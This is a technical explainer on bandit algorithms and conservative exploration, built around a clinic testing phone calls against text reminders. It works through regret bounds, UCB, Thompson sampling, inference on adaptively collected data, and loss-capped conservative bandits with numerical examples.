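Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that no policy can improve on the growth rate of forced sampling when α < 1. At α = 1, they prove the same for policies that call everyone above some threshold. In the ordinary bandit problem without contexts, by contrast, the Lai–Robbins bound rules out bounded regret in general. Goldenshluger and Zeevi found no single policy with the advantages of both, so a clinic would have to guess how its patients are spread around an unknown threshold. If patients' distances from the threshold vary smoothly, α = 1 is a reasonable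 guess, and forced sampling has the better guarantee.

Their simulations support this. With X spread evenly from −1 to 1 and θ = 0, forced sampling had the lowest average regret over 500 runs and the myopic policy had the highest, mainly because many of its runs had high regret. When X was always either −1 or 1, so that no patient was near the threshold, the nearly-myopic policy did best.

Woodroofe had found that the myopic policy is asymptotically optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. Goldenshluger and Zeevi attribute the difference to his assumption that θ lies in a known range but X can take any value. Some patients then have an X so far above the range that a call is certainly better for them, and their outcomes provide data on calls without giving anyone the worse option. For this to happen at the clinic, some patients would have to live so far away that the clinic already knew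 a call would help them.

Later work on contextual bandits uses the condition on patients near the threshold, now usually called the *margin condition*. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) treats it as standard. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) studies models with many context variables, where the bound on regret grows roughly like √n when α = 1 and n^(2/3) without a margin condition.

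### Where the prior comes from

A clinic cannot get a prior for calls from its own log, so results from other clinics are the most useful source. The trials described earlier led to predictions of 60% to 76% for calls. A clinic could centre its prior on 63% and give those trials the weight of ten imaginary calls, starting from Beta(6.3, 3.7), which has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The weight is low because the clinic's own patients may respond differently. Because the mean is above 0.60, even a clinic with one patient left would call.

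The uniform prior is a common choice when there is no such evidence, but it assumes that a rate above 0.90 is as likely as one between 0.50 and 0.60. If rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, the clinic needs a prior over whole reward distributions. Clayton and Berry use one that does not assume a particular shape, and find that the best policy is to continue with the unknown action after a sufficiently good result.

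The figures from Villar and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Each entry below is the highest attendance rate after a text at which a first call is still worthwhile, without discounting:

| Prior for calls | Prior mean | 1 patient left | 40 patients left | 80 patients left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
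| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If texts have an attendance rate of 0.60 and one patient is left, a call is the better choice only under the first prior. With 40 patients left, it is better under all but the last. With 10,000 left, a trial is justified even under Beta(1, 4). Twenty calls would lose 8 attended appointments on average, but the small chance of finding that calls are better would add about 9.5 to the expected total.

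Suppose again that calls bring in either 70% or 50% of patients, and the clinic plans to call 100 of its next 10,000 patients and switch to calls for the rest if more than 60 of them attend. This plan is better than texting everybody as long as the clinic thinks there is at least about a 3% chance that the 70% figure is right. Managers who disagree strongly about whether calls work could still agree to the trial.

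Clinics with different priors would disagree more about when to end the trial. With γ = 0.99 and a success rate of 0.60 for texts, a clinic that starts from Beta(1, 2) goes back to texts if the first call fails. A clinic that starts from Beta(1, 1) goes back after two failures in a row, one that starts from Beta(2, 1) after three, and one that starts from Beta(4, 2) after four. Lattimore notes that a prior's influence normally fades as data accumulate, but that a bandit strategy collects its own data, so the influence fades only if the strategy keeps trying the better action often enough.

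## How do bandit algorithms divide choices between the default and the alternatives?

Backward induction and the Gittins index give exact answers, but a clinic must supply a prior, and the calculations become hard once patients differ. Explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling are four simpler standard algorithms. Suppose each starts from the clinic's log and chooses reminders for the next 10,000 appointments. Calls again bring in either 50% or 70% of patients, so giving a patient the worse reminder reduces expected attendance by 0.1 appointments.

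### Explore-then-commit

The standard version tries each action N times, then takes the one with the highest average reward in every later round. The clinic already has attendance records for texts, so it only needs to call N patients and compare their attendance rate with the recorded 0.60.

A larger N costs more if calls are worse, but makes a wrong final choice less likely. If the two rates differ by Δ, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the probability of a wrong choice to e^(−2NΔ²). Over T appointments, the expected loss is therefore at most about

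NΔ + TΔ · e^(−2NΔ²),

which is smallest at N = ln(2TΔ²)/(2Δ²). With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is 265 calls. If calls are worse, the clinic loses about 27 attended appointments, nearly all of them during the trial. If calls are better, it loses less than one. With only 100 calls, the expected losses are 27 and 21, because the clinic then makes the wrong choice about 2% of the time and keeps to it for 9,900 patients.

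*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* does this calculation for two unknown actions and gets 921 trials of each. The clinic needs far fewer trials because one of its two averages is already accurate.

The method's weakness is that the best N depends on Δ, which the clinic doesn't know. For two actions, Slivkins gives N = T^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3), which works for any Δ. With this N, the clinic makes about 970 calls, for a loss of 97 if calls are worse. With K actions and a suitable N, the expected regret is at most of order T^(2/3) · (K ln T)^(1/3).

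### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy spreads the trials over time. For each patient, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest average so far. Half of the random choices are texts, so with ε = 0.05 a patient gets an exploratory call with probability 0.025.

If calls are worse, the clinic makes about 260 of them and loses about 26 attended appointments. If calls are better, it loses about 70 attended appointments. Some of that loss comes from the random texts it keeps sending, but most comes from bad luck early on. If the first patient called misses the appointment, the average for calls is 0, and the clinic waits about 40 appointments for the next random call, whereas a greedy clinic would never call again.

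A constant ε leads to linear regret, since the clinic goes on making random choices long after it knows the answer. Over 100,000 appointments with worse calls, it would lose about 250. The usual solution is to reduce ε over time:

- Slivkins uses ε = (K ln t / t)^(1/3) for patient t, which gives the same order of regret as explore-then-commit without requiring a known horizon. At the 10,000th patient, ε is still 12%.
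- *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the faster schedule ε = K/(d²t). Regret then grows only like (K ln t)/d², provided d is smaller than the smallest gap between the best action and any other.

The faster schedule requires the clinic to guess a lower limit for the very difference it is trying to measure.

### Upper confidence bounds

The two algorithms so far follow a schedule that ignores the results. UCB algorithms explore an action for as long as the data leave it a reasonable chance of being the best. For each patient, the clinic computes

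UCB(a) = average reward of a + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of times it has taken action a, and takes the action with the highest value. The square root is the *bonus*. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n independent rewards falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most δ/K.

With K = 2 and δ = 0.001, the bonus for texts is √(7.6/20,000), or about 0.02, so their upper bound is 0.62. Calls have n = 0 and an infinite bonus, so the first patient gets a call. After one call the bonus is 1.95, and after 100 calls it is 0.19.

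If calls average 0.50, the clinic first stops calling when their upper bound, 0.50 + √(3.8/n), falls below 0.62, after roughly 270 calls. As the clinic sends more texts, the bonus for texts shrinks too, so calls occasionally have the higher bound again. By the end, the clinic has made about 290 calls and lost 29 attended appointments. If calls average 0.70, their upper bound almost certainly stays above that of texts, and the clinic loses less than one attended appointment.

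The clinic can lose more appointments when the difference between calls and the default is small than when it is large. If calls bring in 58% of patients, the clinic makes about 3,100 of them and loses 62 attended appointments, twice as many as when calls bring in 50%. The number of trials it needs grows roughly like 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference, while the loss per trial shrinks only like Δ. If the difference is smaller still, the loss falls again, because even calling everybody would lose few appointments.

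To prove the regret guarantee, suppose every true mean lies within one bonus of its observed average. When the algorithm picks an inferior action, that action's upper bound must be at least as high as the best action's, and therefore at least as high as the best true mean. The inferior action's true mean is at most two bonuses below its upper bound, so the gap Δ between the two true means is at most twice the bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the action is tried, so the algorithm can pick it only a limited number of times.

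With a fixed δ, there remains a small chance that the clinic gives up on a good action for good. The UCB1 algorithm removes it by letting the bonus grow slowly with time. One version in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* has a bonus of √(ln t / n) and a regret of at most

4 · Σ (ln T)/Δₐ + (2 ln T + 3) · Σ Δₐ,

with the sums over the inferior actions. For two actions, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 decisions, that is about 370, for a clinic that starts without any log. Slivkins also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the gaps, of order √(KT ln T). No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because for any algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order √(KT).

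### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling starts with a prior distribution for each action's mean outcome. For each patient, it draws one random value from each action's current distribution, takes the action with the higher draw, and updates that action's distribution with the outcome. The probability that it chooses a call therefore equals the probability, under the current distributions, that calls have the higher mean.

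With a uniform prior for both actions, the belief about texts after the log is Beta(6001, 4001), concentrated around 0.60. The belief about calls is still uniform, so a draw from it exceeds 0.60 with probability 0.4, which is the chance that the first patient gets a call. A greedy clinic with the same prior would never call anyone.

The probability of a call rises to 0.64 if the first called patient attends and falls to 0.16 if not. That probability is about one in 50 after 100 calls with 50 patients attending, and about one in 500 after 200 calls with 100 attending. If 50% of called patients attend, the clinic makes about 170 calls and loses 17 attended appointments. If 70% attend, it loses about 6 attended appointments on average, mostly in runs where the first few called patients happen to miss theirs.

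Thompson sampling dates from 1933, but the first proof that its regret grows logarithmically came in 2012, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

| Method for the next 10,000 appointments | Loss if calls bring in 50% | Loss if calls bring in 70% | Typical number of calls if they bring in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text everybody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
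| Explore-then-commit, 100 calls | 27 | 21 | 100 |
| Explore-then-commit, 265 calls | 27 | Less than 1 | 265 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 26 | 70 | 260 |
| UCB, δ = 0.001 | 29 | Less than 1 | 290 |
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | 17 | 6 | 170 |
| Call half of all patients | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

The differences between the four algorithms are small compared with the 1,000 attended appointments that a clinic can lose by never trying a call. The figures also depend on the settings. A larger δ would make UCB explore less, and the figure of 265 calls is for a clinic that knows Δ. None of the four algorithms limits how far attendance may fall during the trial, so a clinic that wants such a limit would need to add a constraint.

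### The Lai–Robbins bound and the known default

How little can an algorithm explore? Lai and Robbins answered this in 1985 for algorithms that do reasonably well on every problem, meaning that their regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. Such an algorithm must take each inferior action a number of times that grows at least like the logarithm of T. If N(a) is the number of times it takes action a in T rounds, and μ* is the highest mean, then

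lim inf (T → ∞) E[N(a)] / ln T ≥ 1 / KL(μₐ, μ*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For rewards of 0 or 1,

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each inferior trial costs Δₐ, so regret must grow at least like ln T · Σ Δₐ/KL(μₐ, μ*).

For calls at 0.50 and texts at 0.60, the divergence is 0.0204, so the number of calls must grow by at least about 113 each time the horizon becomes ten times longer. The bound concerns growth over very long horizons, so Thompson sampling's 170 calls in 10,000 appointments don't violate it. Slivkins notes that a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

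When the default's mean is known, the bound differs depending on whether the alternative or the default is worse. Suppose first that calls are worse, at 0.50. The clinic has to rule out another world in which calls bring in slightly more than 60%. Texts have the same mean in both worlds, so only calls can distinguish them. After n calls with a success rate near 50%, the probability of such data in the other world is roughly e^(−n · KL(0.50, 0.60)). If the clinic then stops calling, its expected loss in the other world is proportional to T times this probability. To keep that loss small as T grows, n must be at least about ln T / KL(0.50, 0.60).

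Now suppose calls are better, at 0.70. The clinic already knows how well texts work, so it would learn nothing by sending more. It learns whether calls beat 0.60 by making them, and it loses nothing by making them because they are the better action, so it has no reason to go back to texts.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* sets this as an exercise about a shop with an established product and a new one. A suitable algorithm has regret that stays below a constant if the new product is better, and grows logarithmically if it is worse. For the clinic, one such rule is to call patient t if

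average for calls + √( 3 ln t / (2n) ) ≥ 0.60,

and otherwise to send a text. If calls bring in 70%, the clinic sends a text only when this upper bound has fallen below the true rate. The book's proof for UCB1 shows that this happens at most π²/6 times on average, or about 1.6 times, over any horizon. The expected loss is then at most 0.16 of an attended appointment.

A log of 10,000 texts gives nearly perfect knowledge of the rate for texts, but only if patients keep responding to them as they did before. If both rates were unknown and calls were better, the bound would require about 44 · ln T texts, which is 408 for a horizon of 10,000. The log has about 25 times that many.

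The bound describes an average over many runs, and a typical run may look different. *Thompson sampling* (Han, 2026) proves that the usual version of the algorithm, which uses normal distributions, takes an inferior action about 2σ² ln T/Δ² times in a typical run, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. That agrees with the bound for normal rewards. But the paper also shows that when the random draws come from other distributions, the typical number can grow arbitrarily slowly. Such an algorithm has low regret in most runs but very large regret in a few.

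### Different patients and many alternatives

If calls help some patients and not others, the clinic needs an upper bound for each patient. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed LinUCB for this purpose while working on Yahoo!'s news page. It uses the same linear model as Bastani and colleagues, with a mean reward of x · θₐ for a patient with context vector x. For each action, the algorithm stores

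Aₐ = I + Σ x xᵀ and bₐ = Σ r x,

with the sums over the patients who received that action. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimated coefficients are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ. The algorithm takes the action with the highest score,

x · θ̂ₐ + α · √( xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x ), with α = 1 + √( ln(2/δ)/2 ).

The square root is large for patients who differ from those who have received the action before. After each outcome, the algorithm updates A and b for the action it took.

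Let x = (1, d), where d is the patient's distance from the clinic, scaled from −1 for the nearest patients to 1 for the most distant. With δ = 0.001, α is 2.95. Because of the log, the bonus for a text rises from only 0.03 at an average distance to 0.06 at either extreme. For calls, A is the identity matrix and b is zero, as for any new action. Predicted attendance after a call is therefore 0 for everyone, but the bonus is at least 2.95, so the first patient gets a call.

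Suppose the clinic then calls 100 of the most distant patients. The bonus for calling another one falls from 4.17 to 0.29, and the bonus for calling a patient at an average distance falls from 2.95 to 2.09. For the nearest patients it stays at 4.17, because in this model the calls so far provide no information about them. LinUCB could select nearby patients next and, if the calls don't help them, keep selecting the distant ones.

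With a fixed set of K actions and d context variables, Li and colleagues give a regret bound of order √(KdT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the linear model is correct, which can only be approximately true when the reward is a probability between 0 and 1.

An algorithm that works well with one alternative can nearly abandon a good default when there are many. Suppose the clinic has 20 versions of the phone call, with different scripts, callers and times of day, each of which brings in 50% of patients. UCB would make about 350 calls of each version, 7,000 in total, and lose about 700 attended appointments. Thompson sampling with uniform priors would send the first patient a text only if all 20 draws for calls fell below 0.60, which has a probability of about 0.00004.

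The clinic can reduce this loss by describing each version by a few features, such as the time of day, and assuming a linear model, as before. Each outcome then also gives information about the other versions. Slivkins explains that regret can then depend on the number of features instead of the number of actions, even with infinitely many actions. Basic LinUCB does not use one action's outcomes to learn about the others, since each action has its own coefficients, but Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid version in which the actions share some coefficients. The clinic can also look for an action that is among the best 10%, say, instead of the very best.

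### Bandits and fixed-split tests

An A/B test assigns patients to two actions in fixed proportions and compares the results at the end. If the clinic called half of its next 10,000 patients, it would lose 500 attended appointments whichever reminder was worse. Thompson sampling would lose 17 or 6, depending on which was worse. Few clinics would need a test that large, though. A test with 1,000 patients would lose 50 appointments and detect a difference of ten percentage points about nine times in ten, and the clinic could then use the better reminder for everyone. A bandit algorithm has a modest advantage over a short test like this.

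In return, the test measures the effects of both actions precisely. With 5,000 calls, the standard error of the attendance rate after a call is 0.007. Thompson sampling makes only 170 calls, which gives a standard error of 0.038. That is precise enough to decide against calls, but not to estimate how much worse they are or for whom.

*Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference* (Fiez, Gamez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bandit algorithm can go wrong for a retailer. A marketer had shown message A, the default, on a web page for a year and wanted to know whether message B was better. A Thompson sampling algorithm divided visitors between the two messages, and after day 8 it sent most of them to A. On day 14 the marketer ran a t-test and found no significant difference, because too few visitors had seen B. A few days later, the marketer saw from the daily averages that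 B had done better than A on most days.

The cause was *Simpson's paradox*, in which one action does better in every period but worse overall. It can arise when an algorithm changes how often it chooses each action while the rewards also change over time. Suppose that in a snowy week the clinic's algorithm calls 900 of 1,000 patients and texts the rest, and that 55% of the called patients and 50% of the texted patients attend. The average for calls is below the old average of 60% for texts, so the next week the algorithm calls only 100 patients and texts 900. The weather is better that week, and 70% of the called patients and 65% of the texted patients attend.

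| | Called | Attended after a call | Texted | Attended after a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy week | 900 | 495 (55%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Normal week | 100 | 70 (70%) | 900 | 585 (65%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 565 (56.5%) | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) |

Calls did five percentage points better than texts in each week, but they look seven points worse when the two weeks are combined. The algorithm uses the combined figures, so it would keep sending texts. For the retailer, this made the imbalance worse each day.

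The remedy has three parts. The first is a different measure, the *cumulative gain*, which is the total reward an action would have earned if every visitor had received it. To estimate it, the analyst divides each day's reward from an action by the probability of that action on that day:

Ĝ(a) = Σ r(a, t) / p(a, t).

This is inverse propensity scoring again, applied day by day. For the clinic, it estimates that 1,250 of the 2,000 patients would attend if all were called (495/0.9 + 70/0.1) and 1,150 if all were texted (50/0.1 + 585/0.9), which recovers the five-point advantage of calls.

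Next, Fiez and colleagues replace the ordinary confidence interval with an *always-valid* one. A 95% interval is meant for a single look at the data. An analyst who checks it every day and stops at the first significant result will find false differences much more than 5% of the time. An always-valid interval is wider, so that the chance of its ever being wrong, on any day, stays below a chosen limit δ. For the difference between two cumulative gains, its half-width is

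√( (V + ρ) · ln( (V + ρ)/(ρδ²) ) ),

where V is the estimated variance of the difference and ρ is a constant that the analyst sets in advance.

Finally, they change the algorithm to give all remaining actions equal probability and to drop an action only when the interval shows that another has a higher cumulative gain. With δ = 0.05 and ρ = 200, the clinic would need about 920 patients to drop calls with a 50% attendance rate, and half of those patients would get a call. The clinic would lose about 46 attended appointments, more than with UCB or Thompson sampling, but it would have 460 outcomes for each type of reminder, collected over the same days.

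*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) supports this design with data from marketing experiments that had divided visitors equally among messages. Each message's performance varied considerably from day to day, but the differences between messages were more stable. If those differences are not stable, the algorithm might drop an action today that would have been the best one next month.

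### Tests on data from a bandit

Even if nothing changes over time, an average is biased when earlier results decide how much data the clinic collects. Suppose 50% of patients attend when called, and the clinic calls one patient, stops if that patient misses the appointment, and otherwise calls one more. The average attendance for calls is 0 half of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. The average is too low because the clinic makes a second call only if the first patient attends, when the average is already 1 and another result can't raise it.

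With much more data, ordinary confidence intervals may become valid again. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), standard tests can be badly distorted on data from a bandit algorithm, but they work if the algorithm is *stable*. An algorithm is stable if the number of times it takes each action becomes practically predictable over a long run, regardless of chance results in the early rounds. Many UCB algorithms are stable.

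Han proves that it holds under Thompson sampling for every inferior action, and for the best action if there is only one. If several actions tie for the best, the split between them stays random however long the algorithm runs, and their averages do not follow a normal distribution. This is a problem for testing whether actions differ, because a test's false-alarm rate is defined for the case where they are equally good. Han simulates the correct distribution and takes the intervals from that. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead changes the algorithm, for example by adding a bonus to each action's average, which makes ordinary intervals valid.

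Less is known about contextual bandits. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) notes that earlier work assumed a similar stability condition, and that it is unclear whether ordinary confidence intervals are valid without one.

All these results concern long runs, and 170 calls may be too few for them to apply. An analyst can avoid this problem by weighting each outcome by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the algorithm would make that choice. This works only if the algorithm chooses at random, as epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling do. UCB gives every choice a propensity of 0 or 1. The propensities must also not be too small. After 200 calls with 100 attended, Thompson sampling makes a call with a probability of about 0.002, so a single attended call would count as 500. To get a usable estimate while keeping losses low, a clinic can set a minimum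 probability for calls. With a minimum of 2%, it would on average make at least 200 calls in 10,000 appointments and lose at least 20 attended appointments if half of the patients called attend.

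## How can losses be capped while alternatives are tried?

If calls bring in only 50% of patients, a clinic that uses plain UCB calls roughly the first 270 patients, and attendance during that time is 50% instead of 60%. The loss is small over 10,000 appointments, but a manager who sees the first month's figures may end the trial. *Conservative bandit* algorithms limit the loss at every point in the trial. Wu and colleagues designed them for a company that cannot afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any time.

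### The budget

After every decision t, the total expected reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

Here μ₀ is the default's mean reward and α is the share of it the organisation is willing to lose. With α = 0.1, the clinic must average at least 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. Plain UCB would be below that level for about the first 450 appointments, because 270 calls at 0.50 leave the clinic 10.8 attended appointments short, needing 180 texts to catch up.

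The *budget* is the left side of the inequality minus the right side, and it must never be negative. Each text adds 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 to it. The clinic doesn't know how much a call adds, but in the worst case nobody attends after a call and the budget falls by 0.54. The clinic must therefore send nine texts before its first call. The number of texts depends only on α, because a text adds αμ₀ and a call subtracts at most (1 − α)μ₀. With α = 0.05, the clinic would need 19 texts.

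In the model, the sum starts with the first decision of the trial, so the 10,000 texts in the log add nothing to the budget. If they counted, they would add 600, enough for 1,111 calls in a row even if every one of those patients stayed away, and the cap would hardly restrict the clinic. Cheng (2026) states in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that old data improve the estimates "but receive no deployment budget credit". An organisation that can tolerate an early loss may instead set a starting reserve. A reserve of 5.4 would let the clinic begin with ten calls. The size of the reserve is a management decision and cannot be derived from the log.

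### Conservative UCB

The clinic cannot compute the true budget because it contains the unknown mean of a call. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. For each patient, the clinic takes four steps:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every action. Both bounds for a text are 0.60, since the model treats the default's mean as known. The bounds for a call are the average so far plus and minus a bonus, and the lower one is never below 0.
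2. It finds the action with the highest upper bound, as in plain UCB.
3. It computes what the budget would be if it took that action now and if every call, past and present, were worth only the current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it sends a text.

With N₀ texts and N calls so far, and λ as the lower bound for calls, the estimate in step 3 is

0.06 · N₀ + (N + 1) · (λ − 0.54).

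Suppose calls bring in 70%, the observed average stays close to that, and the bonus is again √(3.8/N). After seven calls the bonus is 0.74, so λ is still 0 and each call has needed nine texts. The eighth call comes at the 80th appointment. From then on λ rises, and the clinic needs only about 30 more texts to allow the next 30 calls. By about the 140th appointment it has sent 102 texts, and it can call everyone after that. About 10 fewer appointments are attended than would have been without the cap.

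If calls bring in 50%, the clinic makes about 380 calls before the upper bound on their attendance rate falls below 60%. It also needs to send about 890 texts to stay within the cap, so the trial takes nearly 1,300 appointments. The clinic loses 38 attended appointments, the same as if it had made the 380 calls in a row, but average attendance during the trial is 57% instead of 50%. The cap therefore adds to the total loss only when the alternative is better than the default.

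### What the cap costs

Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB never breaks the cap and its regret over n decisions is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

K is the number of alternatives, and L grows with the logarithm of n. The first term is the regret of plain UCB. The second is the extra regret caused by the cap, and it doubles when α is halved.

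The proof looks at the last time the clinic has to send a text because the budget is too small. At that point, the texts so far have added less to the budget than the calls could have taken out of it. If calls have a mean of 0.70, N calls can lower the pessimistic budget by at most about

√(L·N) − 0.16 · N,

where 0.16 is 0.70 − 0.54. The uncertainty grows only with the square root of N, while the reward from calls grows with N itself, so the expression has a maximum, L/(4 × 0.16). With L = 3.8 this is 5.9, which takes about 99 texts to cover, close to the 102 above. The theorem needs confidence bounds that hold for all decisions at once, and those are wider. With the simplest bounds in the paper, scaled to rewards of 0 or 1, the clinic would send about 280 texts and lose 28 attended appointments.

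Could a better algorithm avoid the extra term? Theorem 9 says that it could not in the worst case. For any algorithm that respects the cap, and for rewards with normally distributed noise of variance 1, some set of mean rewards leads to an expected regret of at least

max{ K/(51.5 · αμ₀), √(Kn)/7.2 }.

For one alternative and 10,000 decisions, the first quantity is 0.3 and the second is 14. The cap would determine this bound only if the clinic set α below about 0.2%. The theorem also holds for an algorithm that satisfies the cap only at the end of the horizon, so checking the cap less often does not improve the worst case.

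Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst is a simpler method. It sends only texts until the budget could cover the largest total loss that plain UCB might cause, then runs plain UCB. Over 10,000 appointments, that loss is roughly 300 if we set the unspecified constant in the regret bound to 1. Each text adds 0.06 to the budget, so the clinic would have to text 5,000 patients before its first call. If 70% of called patients attend, the clinic loses 500 attended appointments during that wait. Waiting multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), about 17 here.

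Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this calculation asks for far too large a budget. The clinic does not need to save for the whole horizon, because plain UCB's regret grows like C√m over m decisions while the permitted loss grows in proportion to m. If Δ₀ is the difference between the best action and the default, the shortfall is never more than

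C² / (4 · (Δ₀ + αμ₀)).

With C = 3 and Δ₀ = 0.1, that is about 14, or 240 texts. Yang and colleagues prove that saving first and exploring later is as good as any method in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, if the organisation knows Δ₀. The clinic doesn't know Δ₀, but it can assume the most cautious value, 0, and send about 630 texts.

| Method, if calls bring in 70% | Texts needed to pay for the calls | Attended appointments lost to the cap |
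|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | 100 | 10 |
| BudgetFirst, original budget | 5,000 | 500 |
| BudgetFirst, smaller budget, Δ₀ known | 240 | 24 |
| BudgetFirst, smaller budget, Δ₀ assumed to be 0 | 630 | 63 |

These figures are rough because the theorems leave the constants open. Yang and colleagues also refine the lower bound. In their version, the cap adds regret of order KΔ₀/[αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)], which shrinks to zero as the default gets closer to the best action. They note that the earlier bound requires Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀) to be at least 0.9. For the clinic this ratio is at most 0.87, even if every called patient attends, so the refined bound is the relevant one.

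Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations with a default at 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each result. Over 10,000 decisions, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as α approached 0. With α = 0.1 and a long enough horizon, its average regret per decision was nearly as low as plain UCB's. Unbalanced MOSS, which limits the loss only at the end of the horizon, had very low regret but broke the cap in the early rounds.

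If the organisation does not know the default's mean, μ₀, it can estimate it during the trial and use the upper confidence bound wherever a higher μ₀ would make the cap harder to meet. The first call still comes after nine texts, because that number does not depend on μ₀. Not knowing μ₀ raises one constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7, and it made only a small difference in the simulations.

### Different patients and less cautious checks

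*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to linear models in which the best action depends on the context. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible coefficients. Before departing from the default, it finds the coefficients in this set that minimize the total predicted reward of all the non-default actions so far. The same coefficients must apply to every patient, so the algorithm cannot compute the worst case for nearby patients with one set and for distant patients with another. The reward lost because of the cap does not grow with the number of decisions.

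In simulations, CLUCB chose among 100 actions with four features each, and the default was the tenth best. It stayed within the loss cap in every setting tested. Without that constraint, the same algorithm exceeded the cap in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

Conservative UCB and CLUCB are often more cautious than they need to be. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that knows the true budget, which had almost the same regret as plain UCB. The cap itself therefore added little regret in that test, and most of the extra regret came from not knowing how much budget was left.

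The new algorithm makes two changes. First, it estimates past performance from the total reward it has received, minus one margin of error for the whole sum, instead of using a separate lower bound for each action. Second, when the action with the highest upper bound is too risky, it looks for a safe alternative before falling back on the default. The paper generated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the first change alone cut regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. On ratings of 40 jokes by about 19,000 users, the linear version had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

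A clinic with one alternative would gain little from either change. It has no second alternative to fall back on, and one margin for the sum of all calls is about the same as one lower bound for calls. If the clinic had 20 versions of the call and used each equally often, the single margin would be smaller than 20 separate margins added together by a factor of about √20, or 4.5.

The same paper also considers a cap that applies only at fixed checkpoints. If the clinic had to meet the cap only once every 200 appointments, it could call the first 20 patients and text the other 180. The texts would restore the budget even if none of the 20 attended. Under the stricter rule, the clinic would have to spread out the calls, sending nine texts before each one.

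The caps so far apply to expected reward, so chance can still push actual attendance below 54%. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) cap the loss in rewards actually received, and their algorithm always stays within this cap. It departs from the default only if a reward of zero would still leave it within the cap. Du and colleagues prove that the extra regret from the cap does not grow with the horizon, and in their experiments the algorithm had lower regret than Conservative UCB and CLUCB.

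The guarantee requires a default with a known, constant reward, such as interest on a bank deposit. It can be extended to a default whose reward varies within a known range, but the lowest value must be above zero. Texting a patient does not qualify, because the patient may not come and the reward would then be zero. Even a clinic that texts every patient has a 40% chance of breaking the cap on losses at the first appointment.

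*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) covers non-linear models, including neural networks. It uses losses instead of rewards and requires the total loss to stay below 1 + α times the default's. If the clinic allows at most 10% more missed appointments, the limit is 0.44 per patient, each text adds only 0.04 to the budget, and an untried call may use up 0.56. The clinic then needs 14 texts before the first call instead of nine, so it needs to specify whether its 10% refers to attended or missed appointments.

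### Starting from a log of the default alone

Cheng tested how much a log helps when losses are capped. In each simulated run, the algorithm started with 20 logged observations and then chose 200 times among the default and 32 alternatives. Some logs contained varied actions and others only the default. Rewards followed a linear model with five features, and α was 0.05.

One version of the algorithm estimates how far an alternative's reward exceeds 95% of the default's. If the two actions share a feature, most of the uncertainty about that feature cancels out in the difference. With a varied log, this version fell back on the default in 19% of decisions, compared with 88% for a version that bounds the two rewards separately. When the log contained only the default, it still fell back in 92% of decisions.

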